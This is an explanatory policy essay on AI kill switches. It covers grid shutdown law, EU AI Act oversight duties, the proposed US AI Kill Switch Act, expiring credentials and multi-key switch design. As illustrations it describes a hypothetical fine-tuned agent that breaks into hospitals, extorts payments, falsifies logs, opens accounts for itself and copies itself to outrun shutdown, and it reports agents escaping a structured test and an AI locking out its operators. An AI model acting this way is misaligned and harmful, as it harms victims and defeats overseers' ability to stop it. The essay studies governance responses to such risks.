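In a hypothetical example from Colgan and colleagues, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity at a colocation data center, which houses computers for many customers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments it describes as consulting fees. It opens new accounts through the firm's billing relationship and gives the firm falsified logs.

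The developer may still own the base model, and its contract limits what the firm may build and sell. If the firm has broken that contract, the developer can end the license or sue. But the developer has no operational control over the agent or the machines, so ending the license does not stop the agent unless the firm cooperates.

The firm has the right to stop the agent and, at first, the access to do it. But its own logs look normal, so it doesn't know anything is wrong. Even after somebody warns it, nobody has a complete list of the agent's credentials. The firm could end every process it knows about and miss one running on an account the agent opened for itself.

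The data center's operator is in the best position to help because it can switch off the leased machines without understanding the agent. But it may hesitate to cut off a paying customer on a stranger's word. A court order would remove that hesitation, so Colgan and colleagues think it is the realistic way to force a shutdown.

The agent could keep copying itself during the delay. If it started as one copy and every copy set up another each day, there would be 128 (2⁷) copies by the time a court order arrived a week later. They might be in several states and countries, and the order might cover only one building. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can find it, and they argue for it only against slower agents.

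### Why cutting the power is slow

The Brown researchers conclude that if a power cut became necessary tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully carry one out quickly. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because of what its computers are doing to people far away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere before then.

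Emergency powers over electricity mostly serve purposes other than shutting down AI systems. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for example, the energy secretary can order power plants to run and lines to connect during a shortage. A 2025 Texas law requires new large users of power, such as data centers, to have equipment that allows their power to be cut off, but only to protect the grid when electricity is short. A data center may therefore have a physical switch that nobody has clear authority to use against an AI system.

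Cutting the grid connection may not stop the computers. Data centers have batteries and generators for blackouts, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept them running after they lost the grid. Officials would also need to know which building to cut off. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are many more possible sites, which are smaller and less visible.

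The Brown researchers' finding concerns cases where an agent is doing serious damage but the danger isn't plain enough for a utility or a governor to risk breaking the law. A willing data center operator can switch off its own machines and generators at once. The researchers also recognize that in an obvious catastrophe, officials might act first and defend themselves in court later.

### Duties to build a stop in advance

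If orders come too slowly after an accident, a legislature can require someone to have control of a system before one happens. The European Union already does this for trading algorithms and some smart contracts, and its AI Act extends the idea to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety parts in medical devices.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, disregard its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties cover access, knowledge and obedience, but they cover time less well. A person with a stop button would have been too slow to prevent the nine-second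 deletion at PocketOS.

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, Article 14 won't apply to many coding and email agents, because their uses aren't on the high-risk list.

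Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and request a recall under Article 93. It cannot shut down a model directly, so it relies on the provider being able to do so.

The main U.S. proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order them to take these steps. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours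 but would have to obey in the meantime.

The bill covers a company only if it meets all of these tests:

- it operates a system whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing;
- it offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

This leaves out a developer that only publishes weights. It would also leave out the mid-sized firm in the Brown example. The developer of the base model might be covered but have no way to stop the firm's agent. A court or regulator could perhaps read the bill as requiring such a developer to keep a shutdown mechanism in every copy it licenses. The law would then make an owner acquire control, which defenders of ownership say it can do.

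Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, which is a much heavier penalty for a small company than for a giant one. A company whose model brings in more than $20 million a day would lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the model down, so the fine alone might not make it comply. The attorney general could also go to court, and few companies would openly defy a judge.

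More surprisingly, the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, using a research model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone. OpenAI could argue on either ground that the government had no power to order a shutdown. The government could respond that a test stops being structured once the agents leave it. The department can revise which companies and systems the bill covers, but not what counts as an incident, so Congress would do well to settle this question itself.

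Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a Senate bill and another House bill, from Representative Kean.

California has moved in the same direction. Governor Newsom's September order revived the idea of a kill switch, which had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a kill switch alongside independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026), but did not require one. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI,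 Anthropic Releases*, 2026). His term ends in January, so his successor and the Legislature will decide whether to act on them.

In September, by contrast, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. One objection, given in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is that a British switch would not protect the country from systems built in America. This is a fair point about models that run on American machines, but a weaker reason to do nothing, since Britain could still require data centers on its own soil to be able to cut off a dangerous customer.

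### Who decides, and what goes off

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who triggers a compulsory kill switch, what it shuts off, and when a shutdown is justified.

In June, an export order about foreign nationals ended up cutting everyone off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power to shut down advanced models but no coherent legal standard for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this by naming an official and a list of incidents. But the list includes any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could cover Summer Yue's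 email problem if a large enough company had been running the agent. The bill guards against overreaction mainly by requiring the secretary's order to be proportionate.

Deciding what to shut off is partly an engineering question. Feldgoise and colleagues write that a switch can be narrow or broad at almost every level. A network company can block one address or many, and a data center can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who uses an ordinary commercial model, while stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may take several broad measures at once. Somebody has to find the source of the problem, choose the least disruptive measure that would stop it, and reach whoever controls that measure. The bills cover these tasks in much less detail than who can give the order. Colgan and colleagues make the same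 criticism of current proposals in general.

The companies are trying to shorten the process by removing people from it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI system monitoring the reasoning of others. This would suit fast agents, but the company would have to decide in advance when a shutdown is justified, as a trading firm does when it sets automatic limits.

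### Permission that runs out

A kill switch requires somebody to act after something has gone wrong. An alternative is to give an AI agent permission for a limited time and have the agent stop unless somebody renews that permission. The permission then expires even if the owner is asleep, bankrupt or dead.

Websites already use a similar method. They prove their identity with digital certificates, which the issuer can revoke, but revocations often don't reach browsers. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates, now offers some that last only about six days. The expiry date is in the certificate from the start, so browsers don't need a separate message. An AI agent with one-hour credentials would lose them within an hour of its owner refusing to renew them. But if the renewal service failed for two hours, every agent that relied on it would stop, including those doing something important.

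*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more elaborate system of permission. Blycha and colleagues would enter each AI agent in an independent register and tie it to one or more people or companies who are responsible for it. Rules in both legal language and code would set the agent's authority, and software would check each of the agent's actions against them. The responsible person could also revoke that authority, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch". The system could help with the knowledge condition too, since a company dealing with a registered agent would know whom to contact.

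Such a scheme depends on someone checking an agent's permission. A bank, cloud company or airline can turn away an agent whose permission has expired. But an agent that breaks into computers doesn't present credentials, and one that runs on a stranger's machine with its own copy of a model's weights doesn't need to register. The scheme would have had no effect on PlugX. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and they warn of unregistered agents that can copy themselves.

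Requiring a license for the hardware itself would stop some unregistered agents. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) examines "offline licensing", in which an advanced chip needs a license to keep working. An unregistered agent on such a chip would stop when the license ran out, whether or not anyone knew it was there. But chips already in use don't have this feature, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers. Licensing would also give the issuer a great deal of power over chip owners.

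### A switch in the wrong hands

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The title overstates the case, but anything that can stop a system on command is a target for people who want that system stopped.

Telephone networks offer a precedent, since they have features that let the police tap calls with a court's permission. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used such a feature in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Governments can also misuse a lawful switch. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country was offline for about five days. A similar order could turn off an AI model that journalists or an opposition party relied on, or that a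 hospital was using to treat patients.

For hosted models, a legal duty adds less danger than this may suggest, because the developer can already switch them off, and so could a hacker who took over its systems. The danger is greater if a law requires developers to be able to switch off copies on customers' own machines. Every army and hospital that used a licensed model would then have the weakness that Emil Michael feared in the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The same ability might have stopped the agent in the Brown example, so legislators can't get the benefit without some of the risk.

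The design of the switch can reduce the risk. One option is to require several people to agree. Suppose that three people hold keys, that each has a 5 percent chance in a year of losing their key to someone who would misuse it, and that each is available in an emergency 90 percent of the time. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Keys needed | Chance in a year that a wrongdoer can use the switch | Chance that the holders can use it in an emergency |
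|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.01% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of the three keys removes most of the danger of misuse and does little to hinder an emergency shutdown. However, the chances of each key being misused or unavailable won't be independent if all three keyholders work for the same official or keep their keys on the same network.

The switch should also be out of the AI system's reach. In the Washington Examiner's opening scenario, a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A switch that relied on those passwords would fail too. According to Blycha and colleagues, NVIDIA released a platform in September that can quarantine an escaping agent from separate hardware. This makes such sabotage harder, but only on machines where the platform is installed.
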